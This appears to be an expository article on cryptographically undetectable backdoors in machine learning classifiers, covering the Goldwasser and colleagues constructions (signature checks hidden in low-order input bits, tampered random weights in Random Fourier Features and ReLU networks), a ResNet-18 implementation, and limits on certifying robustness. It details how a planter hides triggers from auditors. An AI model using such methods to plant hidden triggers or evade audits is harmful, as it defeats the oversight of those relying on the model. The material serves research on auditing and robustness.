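# Undetectable backdoors and the certification of adversarial robustness

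## Robustness claims, hidden backdoors and the tools needed to compare them

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change the model's output at will. It is undetectable if nobody with realistic computing power can tell a model with the backdoor from one without it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines such backdoors precisely and proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a dishonest trainer can plant them. The result matters to anyone who uses a model trained by someone else and wants assurance that small, deliberate changes to an input will not change the model's answer. Researchers call that property adversarial robustness, and certification is the attempt to prove that a model has it.

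The 2022 paper illustrates the problem with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a provider named Snoogle. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. Snoogle would find it hard to lie about the error rate, because the bank can easily measure it on held-out data. However, Snoogle can build in a mechanism that only Snoogle knows how to trigger, and then sell a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells an applicant which few bits of the profile to change, perhaps the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

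Held-out data will almost never expose this. Suppose one ordinary profile in a trillion sets off the mechanism by accident. A bank that tests ten thousand profiles then has about a one in a hundred million chance of finding one. The bank would have to test for robustness as well as accuracy, and Goldwasser and colleagues set out to determine whether it can. Snoogle is the planter, the party that trains or alters the model and keeps the secret. An auditor is anyone, such as the bank, who checks the delivered model without having the secret.

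### Small changes and how to measure them

A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to each input, which is a list of d numbers. In the simplest case there are two labels, +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A perturbation is a list of d small numbers that someone adds to the input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ₀ norm counts the entries that change, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any entry.

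A robustness claim has a definite meaning only if it names a norm, because the same change can be small in one norm and large in another. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. Brightening every pixel by one step gives a perturbation of size 1 in ℓ∞, 100 in ℓ₂ and 10,000 in ℓ₀. Turning one black pixel white gives 255 in ℓ∞, 255 in ℓ₂ and 1 in ℓ₀. A model could withstand either change and fail under the other. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their backdoors need only changes that are small in both ℓ₀ and ℓ∞, whereas some earlier attacks altered a single entry by a very large amount.

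An adversarial example is an input x′ close to a given input x that the model classifies differently, and the radius of a robustness claim is the largest perturbation it covers. Honestly trained models have many adversarial examples. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who can only query a classifier can typically evade it with fewer than a thousand queries. Geometry partly explains why adversarial examples are so common. In d dimensions, a random input very probably lies within a distance of order √d of the boundary between the two labels, for any classifier that assigns each label to a reasonable share of inputs. Backdoors can work with much smaller perturbations. Goldwasser and colleagues put the perturbation their backdoors require at about d^ε for some small ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, and ignoring constants,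 this is 10, compared with 100 from the geometric argument.

The standard way to score a model against such changes is the robust loss. Ordinary loss is the average penalty for mistakes over the data. Robust loss allows an adversary to choose the worst perturbation Δ within a ball B for each example before the averaging takes place:

r(h) = E[ max over Δ in B of ℓ(h(X + Δ), Y) ]

Here X is a random input, Y is its correct label and ℓ is the penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, r(h) is the share of inputs on which some permitted perturbation produces a mistake. A backdoor that works on every input raises this share to 1 once the ball is large enough to contain the planter's changes, because those changes make the model wrong wherever it was right, and the inputs it already got wrong need no change. The backdoor can do this without changing the ordinary loss.

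### Two kinds of robustness claim

Nobody can compute the maximum in that formula by trying every perturbation, so people make one of two claims about robustness.

One robustness claim is "our attacks found nothing". A tester runs a chosen set of attacks on test inputs and reports the model's empirical robustness, which is the share of inputs on which no attack found an adversarial example. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust there. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, and the true loss may be far higher. The claim usually comes from the developer or from testers it hires, and the bank and its customers have to rely on it. They are trusting that the testers thought of whatever Snoogle thought of. The record is discouraging even where nobody was hiding anything. NIST recounts that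 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences. It still considers adversarial testing worthwhile, since testing can close off many lines of attack and make the rest harder.

The other claim is that no adversarial example exists within a stated radius of a given input, and a sound certificate proves this for a stated norm. The developer, an outside laboratory or the buyer can produce a certificate by running a verification procedure, such as one that calculates from the weights how far a perturbation could move the output. Anyone relying on the certificate has to trust the mathematics and how it was carried out, but does not have to trust the trainer or assume that someone thought of every attack. A planted example is still an adversarial example, so a sound certificate rules it out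 within the radius. Certificates also bound the robust loss from above, because a correctly classified input with a certificate cannot contribute to it. According to NIST, some certification methods lower accuracy and others require heavy computation. An input without a certificate may or may not have an adversarial example within the radius.

### What an auditor can see and compute

An auditor with query access can send inputs to the model and observe its answers, as a customer of a cloud service does. An auditor with access to the weights has the model itself, including every number that training produced and how the parts connect. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) includes the training data in this second kind of access, and explains that a backdoor is harder to hide from someone with the weights because they can run every test that queries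 allow and also inspect the model's internals. However, NIST warns that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in a model's weights in the way they often can in open-source code.

These situations are usually called black-box and white-box, which can be confusing because NIST uses those terms for how much an attacker knows about a system, while the 2022 paper uses them for how much the auditor knows. The planter made the model and so knows all of it in either case.

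The theorems also limit what an auditor can compute, and stating this limit requires four concepts from cryptography. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n, a number that measures how hard the secret should be to find. Sorting n records is efficient, but trying all 2ⁿ keys of n bits is not. A probability is *negligible* if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) for all large enough n. The chance of guessing an n-bit key on the first try, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible, but a probability of 1/n¹⁰ is not.

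Two families of distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm, given a sample from one of them, can tell which it came from with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is computationally indistinguishable from true coin tosses, even though someone with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every seed.

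A *digital signature scheme* consists of three algorithms. Gen creates a secret signing key and a public verification key, Sign uses the secret key to sign a message, and Verify uses the public key to accept or reject the signature. If a software company signs its updates this way, any laptop with the public key can check that an update is genuine but cannot produce a valid signature itself. The scheme is secure if a forger who has obtained signatures on many messages of their choice still has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is about the weakest assumption cryptographers work with. One of the 2022 backdoors puts a signature check inside the classifier.

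### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

Goldwasser and colleagues define a classifier backdoor as two efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate, together with a set S of inputs on which the backdoor must work.

Backdoor is a training procedure. It draws labelled examples from the data distribution, takes the security parameter n, and returns a classifier g along with a backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′. Two conditions tie them together:

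- ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ, in a norm fixed beforehand, for every x;
- g(x′) = −g(x), for every x in S.

In the loan example, Snoogle runs Backdoor instead of honest training, Activate is the profile-cleaning service, and γ limits how much of the profile the service may change. Activate's output x′ is a planted example. For models that return a number between −1 and 1 instead of a label, Activate also receives a target, either −1 or +1, and must bring the model's output within a tolerance β of it. The key may contain a full copy of the model, so the planter can consult the model when deciding how to change an input. The input must also have more than n entries, or at least more than n bits.

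These conditions do not yet require secrecy. An honest classifier would meet them if a well-known attack always succeeded on it, with the attack serving as Activate. Secrecy comes from the further requirement that the model appear to have no backdoor.

### Innocent compared with what

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to a baseline training algorithm, Train, the honest procedure that the client believes took place. Train is randomized because it samples data and, for many models, starts from random weights. For each n, it therefore produces a distribution of classifiers, and Backdoor produces another. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the auditor in question cannot distinguish the two families of distributions formed as n varies. The 2022 paper defines three versions of undetectability, and later work has added a statistical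 one.

| Kind of undetectability | What the auditor sees | Gap the definition allows |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Averages over the data, such as the error rate | At most a stated ε |
| Black-box | Answers to queries of the auditor's choice | Negligible, for every efficient auditor |
| White-box | All the weights and connections | Negligible, for every efficient auditor |
| Statistical | All the weights and connections | Tends to zero as the model grows, for every auditor, efficient or not |

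The first row describes a bank that looks only at accuracy. The second and third rows differ considerably. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) observes that an efficient auditor who can only send queries cannot detect the signature backdoor, but someone who reads the weights can see its verification logic.

All these definitions compare two distributions of models rather than classifying individual models as clean or backdoored. Honest training could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, produce exactly the same weights as Backdoor. The two models would then have the same adversarial examples and differ only in their history and in what somebody knows about them. An auditor who has a single model file is trying to determine which procedure produced it, and undetectability means that no efficient test can do this appreciably better than guessing.

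If Train yields accurate models, Backdoor must too, because otherwise the error rate would reveal the backdoor. Planted examples must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The choice of baseline also matters. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box constructions of 2022 concern networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the auditor a natural null hypothesis to test. A downloaded pre-trained model has fixed weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. Until someone specifies a Train for such a model, calling its backdoor undetectable in the formal sense has no clear meaning. A strange baseline can also make a backdoor too easy to hide. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise this objection to a later construction, in which even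 the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

The same critics complain that the 2022 paper never examines whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples just as good as the planter's. The complaint is fair, but how much it matters depends on how common adversarial examples are in honest models. The key may be of little use if honest models have many that anyone can find. It is very useful if they have none, because an auditor who found even one adversarial example would then have exposed the model as dishonest.

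Bogdanov and colleagues define the statistical version using total variation distance, the largest gap between the two distributions that any test can achieve, and require it to shrink to zero. This is not necessarily stronger than white-box undetectability, because shrinking to zero is a weaker requirement than being negligible. In their construction, the first layer compresses inputs of length n to m numbers, and the distance is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. They show that an efficient test achieves a gap of that order by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights. If n is a hundred times m, the gap is around a tenth, ignoring constants. Their backdoor is used to find distant inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output, the reverse of a planted example. The 2022 backdoors are secure only against efficient auditors, since an auditor with unlimited time could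 search for the secret and find it. NIST is therefore mistaken in calling them "information-theoretically undetectable".

A separate property is non-replicability, which means that planted examples are of no use for making new ones. If the bank obtained many cleaned profiles, for example, they would not help it make another. Formally, an attacker who can request planted examples for many inputs of their choice must be at most negligibly better at producing a new adversarial example than an attacker who has only the model. Returning one of the examples received does not count. Goldwasser and colleagues make the requirement comparative because the model may also have natural adversarial examples, which no definition could prevent an attacker from finding.

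### Backdoors from poisoned data

Most of the literature on backdoors deals with data poisoning. In BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigns any image bearing the patch to that class. The attacker tampers only with the data and leaves the training to others, and the altered examples can leave traces that defenders look for in the data and in the model's internal representations. In the attacks that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, the attacker controls the training and can leave the data untouched. They allow that their Backdoor algorithm could in principle work by poisoning, but they expect that existing statistical defences would catch it. In work on poisoning, "undetectable" has mostly meant that known scanners missed the backdoor, though a later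 scanner might find it. In the 2022 theorems, it means that any efficient method of detection would break a cryptographic assumption.

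## How a signature check gives every input a planted example

A planter can meet the black-box definition without changing the training. Goldwasser and colleagues take any finished classifier h and add a mechanism that checks each input for a rare pattern. If the pattern is present, the mechanism replaces h's answer with one the planter chooses, and otherwise it leaves h's answer unchanged. The planter needs no training data for this. The pattern is hard to choose because ordinary inputs must almost never contain it, yet the planter must be able to write it into any input with a small change.

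### A checksum that almost no input passes

The warm-up version in the 2022 paper uses a simple checksum and no cryptography. Take an input of d real numbers and record only their signs, as 1 for zero or above and 0 for below. The planter divides the d positions into n blocks of nearly equal size and draws a secret string v of n random bits. The number n might be 2,048, with d much larger. An input passes the checksum if every block has an odd number of 1s where the matching bit of v is 1, and an even number where it is 0. The planter also picks one position, x_out, to carry the answer. The altered classifier g then returns

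- h(x), if x fails the checksum;
- the sign of x_out, if x passes.

Any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the draw of v, since each block has the right parity with probability one half, independently of the others. But the planter, who knows v, can make any input pass. They first give x_out the sign of the label they want. Then, in each block with the wrong parity, they flip the sign of one number other than x_out. This changes at most n + 1 numbers.

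A toy case has nine numbers in three blocks, with signs 110, 101 and 001, and v = 101. Let x_out be the last number of the middle block, which is positive, meaning approval. To get a refusal, the planter makes it negative. This changes the middle block to 100, which has odd parity, but v requires even parity, so the planter flips another sign in that block. The first block also has the wrong parity and needs one flip, while the third is already correct. The planter needs three changes in total, within the limit of four for three blocks.

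Only the signs of the numbers change, not their magnitudes, so on bounded inputs each change is bounded too. A flip still moves a number by twice its magnitude, so a careful planter would flip the numbers closest to zero.

This backdoor is already safe from an auditor who can only send queries. Until a query passes the checksum, the network answers exactly as h does, and each failed query rules out only one of the 2ⁿ possible strings v. After q queries, the chance that one of them matched v is at most q/2ⁿ. But anyone who inspects the network can read v. Planted examples also reveal v, which makes the backdoor replicable. Someone who knows the blocks needs only one planted example, because its n parities are v. Without the blocks, it takes more, perhaps about d examples with sufficiently varied signs. These all satisfy the same n linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination recovers.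 In the loan story, a rival could buy enough cleaned profiles from Snoogle to open its own cleaning service.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The checksum fails because recognising the pattern and producing it require the same secret. A digital signature scheme uses a different key for each, so the planter can put the public verification key in the model and keep the signing key secret.

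In the formal construction the input is a string of d bits and n is the length of a signature, with d larger than n + 1. Goldwasser and colleagues read the input as three pieces (w, y, σ). The last piece, σ, fills n bits and is the place for a signature. The piece y is a single bit that selects a label, and w is everything else. With vk as the verification key, the altered classifier is

g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts;

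g(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

So y = 0 gives approval and y = 1 gives refusal. The algorithm Backdoor runs the honest training to get h, generates a key pair, and builds g from h and vk. The backdoor key is the signing key. To make a planted example from x, Activate keeps w unchanged, sets y to the wanted label, signs the pair (w, y), and replaces σ with the signature.

As Goldwasser and colleagues recount, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already used signatures to protect a classifier against adversarial examples. They built a learning task in which genuine inputs carry a signature that the classifier checks. Adversarial examples exist, but no efficient attacker can find them, because altering an input without being detected would require forging a new signature. The 2022 backdoor also relies on signatures being hard to forge, but one party has the key and can sign altered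 inputs.

### The proof

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, then for every efficient training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Only the signature scheme requires this assumption. The proof must establish the distance bound and the two security properties.

The inputs x and x′ agree on all of w, so they differ in at most the n bits of σ and the bit y. Their ℓ₀ distance is therefore at most n + 1. The ℓ₂ distance between two bit strings is the square root of the number of positions where they differ, so ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ √(n + 1). The ℓ∞ distance can be 1, the largest possible between bit strings, so the bound is uninformative in that norm unless the bits are part of larger numbers.

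Black-box undetectability follows from the security of the signature scheme, because an efficient auditor that could tell g from h by sending queries could be used to forge signatures. The two classifiers can differ only on queries that contain a valid signature, so the auditor must send such a query with more than negligible probability. Someone who has only the public key vk can train h honestly, combine it with vk to form g, answer the auditor's queries, and run Verify on each of them. The first query that passes contains a valid signature on a message that nobody signed.

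The argument still holds if the auditor can inspect g. The verification key is public and h contains no secret, so the forger could give the auditor the entire description of g and reach the same contradiction. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore make a stronger claim than black-box undetectability, that no efficient procedure can find even one input on which g and h differ, with or without the weights. It also follows that g is as accurate as h. If more than a negligible share of ordinary data contained valid signatures, one could forge signatures by drawing data at random.

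To prove non-replicability, suppose an attacker has the full description of g and planted examples for inputs of their choice. Suppose they then produce two nearby inputs with different labels, neither of which is among the examples they received. If either input contained a valid signature, that signature would be a forgery, because the planter never issued that message-signature pair. This step needs strong signature security, under which a new signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery. Under a weaker definition, an attacker might be able to get a new planted example by changing a few bits of an old signature while keeping it valid.

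So neither input contains a valid signature, and their labels differ because h labels them differently. We still have to show that the attacker could have found such a pair of inputs without the planter's help. The attacker can generate their own key pair and replace the verification key in g with their own. They can then sign anything, so they can do what the planter did and run the same strategy as before against the modified model. The labels of the resulting pair of inputs again come from h. Since g agrees with h on these inputs, they work against the original model too. The planter's examples therefore improved the attacker's chances by a negligible amount at most.

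The published definition for classifiers has a small gap because it bars received examples from only one position in the pair. Read literally, it lets an attacker who has learned nothing win by returning an original input and its planted version in reverse order. The argument above closes the gap by barring received examples from both positions.

When h has no adversarial examples, every input to g still has one, because the planter can sign any w together with either label. But nobody without the signing key can find a new one, even after seeing many, so g behaves like a perfectly robust classifier for everyone except the planter and those the planter helps.

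### How small the change is in an image

The loan application is a poor fit for this backdoor. A 512-bit signature takes up about 154 decimal digits, and no bank form has that many unimportant digits, whereas images have plenty of room for the signature.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The planter reserves the lowest bit of 512 values for the signature and the lowest bit of one more for y. The remaining 24,063 bits form w. Changing a lowest bit moves a brightness value by one step, or 1/255 after rescaling. The ℓ∞ change is therefore at most 1/255, about 0.004, and the ℓ₂ change is at most √513/255, about 0.089. About half the reserved bits will already be correct by chance, so a typical ℓ₂ change is nearer 0.063. With ten classes instead of two, y needs four bits, and the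 ℓ₂ bound is still about 0.089.

Robustness benchmarks on images of this size commonly use a radius of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ₂. The planted example lies at one eighth of the first radius and less than a fifth of the second. A developer's claim of robustness at either radius would be false for every input to this model, but a tester running the best available attacks would get the same results as on the honest model. In ℓ₀ the planted example is relatively far away, because 513 values are a sixth of the image. A claim of robustness to changes in twenty values, for example, could still be true of the backdoored model.

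### A working version

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built an attack of this kind for image classifiers. They placed a signature verifier next to an ordinary trained network. A decoder extracts a message and a signature from the lowest bits of certain pixels. If the signature is valid, the verifier replaces the network's prediction with a wrong class.

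Ngo and colleagues tested it with the network ResNet-18 on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, whose images are the size used above, and the larger ImageNet. With Ed25519, a scheme whose signatures are 512 bits long, embedding valid signatures in the right place cut accuracy from 92.3% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.1% to 1.0% on ImageNet. When they embedded the same data at the wrong pixels, accuracy stayed at the clean model's level, and they report that a single misplaced pixel kept the backdoor from triggering. They also tried Dilithium2, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Its 2,420-byte signatures are too long for the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image, but the backdoor worked just as well with them on ImageNet.

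Extracting a Dilithium2 signature and its message took up to 25.8 times as long as classification with ResNet-18, though the ratio was smaller for larger networks. Under the formal definition of black-box undetectability, the auditor sees only the model's answers. A customer who also timed those answers might well notice the delay, because the decoder has to check every image for a signature.

The implementation's more important departure from the theorem is in what it signs. In the 2022 construction, the signature covers all of w, so it is invalid for any other input. Ngo and colleagues instead sign a short text chosen by the attacker together with the image's correct label, so the signature doesn't depend on the rest of the image. It seems that someone who obtained one planted image could therefore copy all of its lowest bits into another image of the same size, and the verifier would accept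 them again. The security of the signature scheme doesn't prevent this, because the copier doesn't need to forge a signature. The paper repeats the proof of non-replicability, but that proof requires the signed message to include everything outside the signature, which it doesn't do here.

The theorem concerns detection through queries, so it does not establish the claim by Ngo and colleagues that the attack is impossible to prevent under standard assumptions. Their own finding about the misplaced pixel suggests that anything that disturbs the lowest bits would stop this version.

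The model's owner can use the same verifier as a watermark. The owner prepares 100 images with deliberately wrong labels, and a model that reproduces all of those labels when given valid signatures must be the owner's. The watermarked models scored 100% on this test. Without valid signatures, they scored 14% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. The verifier can also restrict access, so that the model gives useful answers only to users with the right key. With a wrong key, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. A third use is to trace leaks by giving each user's copy its own set of wrong labels. Among 100 simulated users, no copy matched another user's labels on more than 23% of the CIFAR-10 test or 2% of the ImageNet test. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark does not stop a thief from training a new model on the old one's answers.

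### Inputs that are not bits

The proof assumes that inputs are strings of bits, but neural networks accept any real numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this easy to repair, for example by letting the sign of each number encode a bit. The repair is easy for the networks in their construction, because those networks are made of units that output exactly 0 or 1, and a first layer of these units converts any input to bits before the signature check.

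Most modern networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from 0 to 1, and there is always a range of inputs between the two that count as neither. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can exploit this in block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size chunks under a secret key. The natural ReLU versions of these ciphers can be broken in linear time if the attacker can feed them numbers other than 0 and 1. The attack succeeded every time against the full version of AES-128, a widely used cipher.

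A signature check is in less danger than a cipher because the network contains no secret key to steal. But the ReLU circuit might accept an input that encodes no valid signature, and an auditor might find that input by ordinary optimisation and expose the backdoor. To address this, Gerault and colleagues give a general method for building any cryptographic function into a ReLU network with a proof of security. The method adds a constant number of layers and a linear number of neurons. It is less clear whether such proofs still hold when real computers round numbers. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) report a floating-point attack on the protected version of AES.

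### What someone who opens the network can see

An auditor who has the weights and recognises the verification circuit can conclude that the planter tampered with the model, and can cut the circuit out. But the auditor still can't produce a planted example, even though they may have excellent reason to believe that, if the planter generated the keys properly, one exists within √(n + 1) of every input.

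Goldwasser and colleagues show that the circuit that checks the signature can at least be shallow, which makes it less conspicuous. In any signature scheme, the signer can include a full transcript of the verification in the signature, so the network only has to check that every small step of the transcript is correct. This takes a fixed number of layers, however complicated the original scheme was.

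A particular lattice-based signature scheme reduces the check to four layers. A signature in this scheme is a string of bits that solves a system of linear equations modulo a number q, with coefficients that depend on the message. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit. The second computes the weighted sums in the equations and applies a sine function to each. If the two sides of an equation differ by z, then sin(πz/q) is close to zero exactly when z is close to a multiple of q, so the sine does the modular arithmetic. The third layer checks that every result is close enough to zero, and the fourth combines these checks into a single yes or no. The network therefore accepts approximate solutions, but under the usual assumption about lattices a forger cannot find even those. Adding the check to a classifier that already has four or more layers does not make it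 deeper.

Such a circuit might look more like the product of ordinary training, but Goldwasser and colleagues say they cannot prove it undetectable to someone who reads the weights. They also do not expect much from program obfuscation, which scrambles code while preserving what it computes. Obfuscation could make the backdoor harder to remove without wrecking the classifier, but its standard form does not guarantee that a scrambled network looks like an honestly trained one. They left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Their own white-box construction is replicable, because comparing a single planted example with its original reveals the backdoor key.

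## How tampered randomness hides a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

An auditor who reads the weights can spot the signature check because honest training would never produce such a circuit. To avoid detection, the planter can tamper with random numbers that honest training also uses, instead of adding a circuit. Many training procedures start with random weights, and some never change part of them. An auditor expects those weights to look like noise, so the planter needs numbers that look random but contain a pattern only the planter can exploit.

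Goldwasser and colleagues use tampered randomness to hide backdoors in two simple kinds of network. In both cases, the planter runs the client's training algorithm faithfully on the client's data and tampers only with the random number generator. The auditor may see everything that results, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

### Random Fourier Features

The main construction uses a learning method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. A plain linear classifier multiplies the entries of an input by fixed weights, adds them up and looks at the sign of the total, so it can only draw a flat boundary between two labels. Rahimi and Recht first convert the input x into m new numbers, or features, and then train a linear classifier on those. Each feature has the form

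φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Here g is a list of d numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the matching entries of g and x and adds the results. Each feature is a wave across the space of inputs. The list g determines the wave's direction and the spacing between its crests, and b shifts the wave along that direction.

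The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_m φ_m(x))

With enough waves, this sum can produce curved boundaries about as well as the Gaussian kernel, an established method that compares new inputs with the training examples. As a neural network, h has one hidden layer of cosine units. Their incoming weights g and biases b are drawn at random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights w.

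### A key that flips every feature

The planter picks a secret list of d numbers, s, which is the backdoor key. They then draw each g from a special distribution in which ⟨g, s⟩ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −12.5. To make a planted example from x, the planter adds s to it. The effect on a single feature is

φ(x + s) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, s⟩)

Now write ⟨g, s⟩ as j + ½ + δ, where j is a whole number and δ is a tiny error. The added angle is then 2πj + π + 2πδ. The part 2πj consists of full turns, which leave a cosine unchanged, and the part π is a half turn, which reverses its sign. So

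φ(x + s) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2πδ) ≈ −φ(x)

Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, which makes the feature cos 36°, or about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 7.5, adding the key brings the total to 7.6, which is seven full turns plus 216°, so the feature becomes about −0.81.

The same s changes the sign of all m features. Their weighted sum then changes sign too, whatever the weights w are, so h(x + s) = −h(x). The planter doesn't need to influence w or know it in advance.

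The small errors δ could stop the backdoor from flipping inputs very close to the boundary. Each feature differs from its exact negative by at most 2π|δ|, so if the weights w have length 1, the whole sum is off by at most 2π√m times the largest |δ|. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the honest sum is always at least some inverse polynomial in m away from zero, and the planter can make δ small enough to keep the error below that distance. This assumption is a minor restriction, because it excludes only inputs right next to the boundary, which ordinary attacks flip most easily.

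In the loan example, Snoogle's cleaning service would add the same numbers, the key, to every profile, which makes this backdoor replicable. Adding the key a second time would undo the cleaning, because ⟨g, 2s⟩ is almost a whole number.

The key changes d^(1/c) of the d entries and has ℓ₂ norm 2d^(1/(2c)), where c is a whole number that the planter chooses. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, it changes 100 entries and has norm 20. With c = 4, it changes ten entries and has norm 6.3. In both cases, the root-mean-square change to those entries is 2. Whether that is small depends on the scale of the data. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, for instance, adding 2 to one of them puts it outside the valid range. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that an outsider can find stronger adversarial examples for this network without the key.

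The client can train w with any efficient method, including methods that produce certifiably robust linear classifiers. Those methods protect the linear layer against small changes in its input features, but the key reverses every feature.

### Why an auditor would have to solve lattice problems

With an honest g, ⟨g, s⟩ follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the norm of s. If that norm is 20, the fractional part of ⟨g, s⟩ is almost perfectly uniform between 0 and 1. With a planted g, the fractional part is always close to 0.5. Someone who knows s can therefore recognise a backdoored model by checking a few features, but an auditor has to find s first.

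The honest lists g form a round cloud of points in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The planted ones form nearly the same cloud, but they lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, a distribution cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. If s has norm 20, neighbouring layers are 0.05 apart. An honest g in 10,000 dimensions has a length of about 100 and is at most 0.025 from a layer. The averages and variances in all directions stay practically the same, so spectral defences, which were developed against data poisoning and look for directions with unusual variance, don't help here.

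To rule out even cleverer tests, the proof shows that any efficient test that detected the tampering would also solve problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of basis vectors, like the corners of a skewed grid. If the dimension is high and the basis vectors are long and badly skewed, finding short vectors appears very hard. One version of the problem asks whether the shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or above it by some polynomial factor. Another asks for a full set of independent vectors that are all within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve at least one of these problems. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption.

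The link between lattices and pancakes is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of standard normal numbers. Either each z is uniformly random between 0 and 1, or it is the fractional part of

⟨y, s⟩ + e

where s is a secret vector and e is a small normal error. The solver has to tell which is the case. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. Their result requires the norm of s to be at least twice the square root of the dimension, which explains the size of the backdoor key. It also covers the hardest lattices, so a solver that works only on randomly generated pairs would already break lattices that nobody chose at random.

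Goldwasser and colleagues keep only the lists y whose z is close to ½, which produces pancakes at the half-integers. They keep the key sparse by doing this in a small dimension k = d^(1/c) and then hiding the result in the full dimension d. They place the k numbers at random secret positions and fill the other positions with ordinary normal samples.

Suppose an efficient auditor could tell backdoored models from honest ones. Someone with a batch of lists that are either honest or planted could use them as the g's, finish the training and give the auditor the model. This model would be exactly an honest one if the batch was honest and exactly a backdoored one if it was planted, so the auditor's verdict would identify the batch. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient procedure can do that. The argument works for any data and any efficient way of training w, because everything after the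 draw of the g's is the same in both cases.

The proof relies on the hardness of lattice problems in dimension k, which is far smaller than d. With d = 10,000 and c = 4, k is only ten, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy. An auditor would still have to work out which ten positions matter, but the proof does not account for that difficulty. Lattice-based encryption today uses dimensions of several hundred. For k = 500 with c = 2, the planter would need an input of 250,000 numbers, and the key would have a norm of about 45. A planter who wants smaller changes therefore has to accept weaker secrecy or find a client with larger inputs.

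Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. The theorem covers only networks whose random starting weights stay fixed during training, but in most neural networks gradient descent adjusts those weights.

### A version with ReLU units

A second construction replaces the cosines with ReLU units. The baseline training algorithm draws each vector g from the standard normal distribution and sets a threshold τ from the data. The resulting classifier computes the features max(0, ⟨g, x⟩) for an input x and approves the input if their average exceeds τ.

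The planter draws each g with some extra variance θ along a secret direction ν, which has length 1 and only k nonzero entries. To activate the backdoor, they add a multiple λν of ν to the input, which spreads out the inner products ⟨g, x⟩. Since a ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, a wider spread raises the average output. For normally distributed inner products with standard deviation σ, this average is σ/√(2π), and it exceeds τ when λ is large enough. The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals.

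Finding ν from the weights is a case of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Its hardness depends on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a large group of n people in which a coin toss decides whether any two are friends. Someone then secretly selects far fewer than √n of them and makes them all friends with one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered group from an unaltered one.

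The conditions in the 2022 paper allow any k below √d and any bounded θ, but some of these choices make the backdoor detectable. Take d = 10,000 inputs and m = 10,000 features, with θ = 1, k = 10 and the nonzero entries of ν equal in size. The weights attached to the ten secret inputs then have variance 1.1 instead of 1. An auditor can estimate the variance for each input to within about 0.014 by averaging the squares of its 10,000 weights, so those ten would stand out. With k = 100 the variance is 1.01, which is too close to 1 for this test to detect. The planter must therefore choose k close to √d or let θ shrink as d grows.

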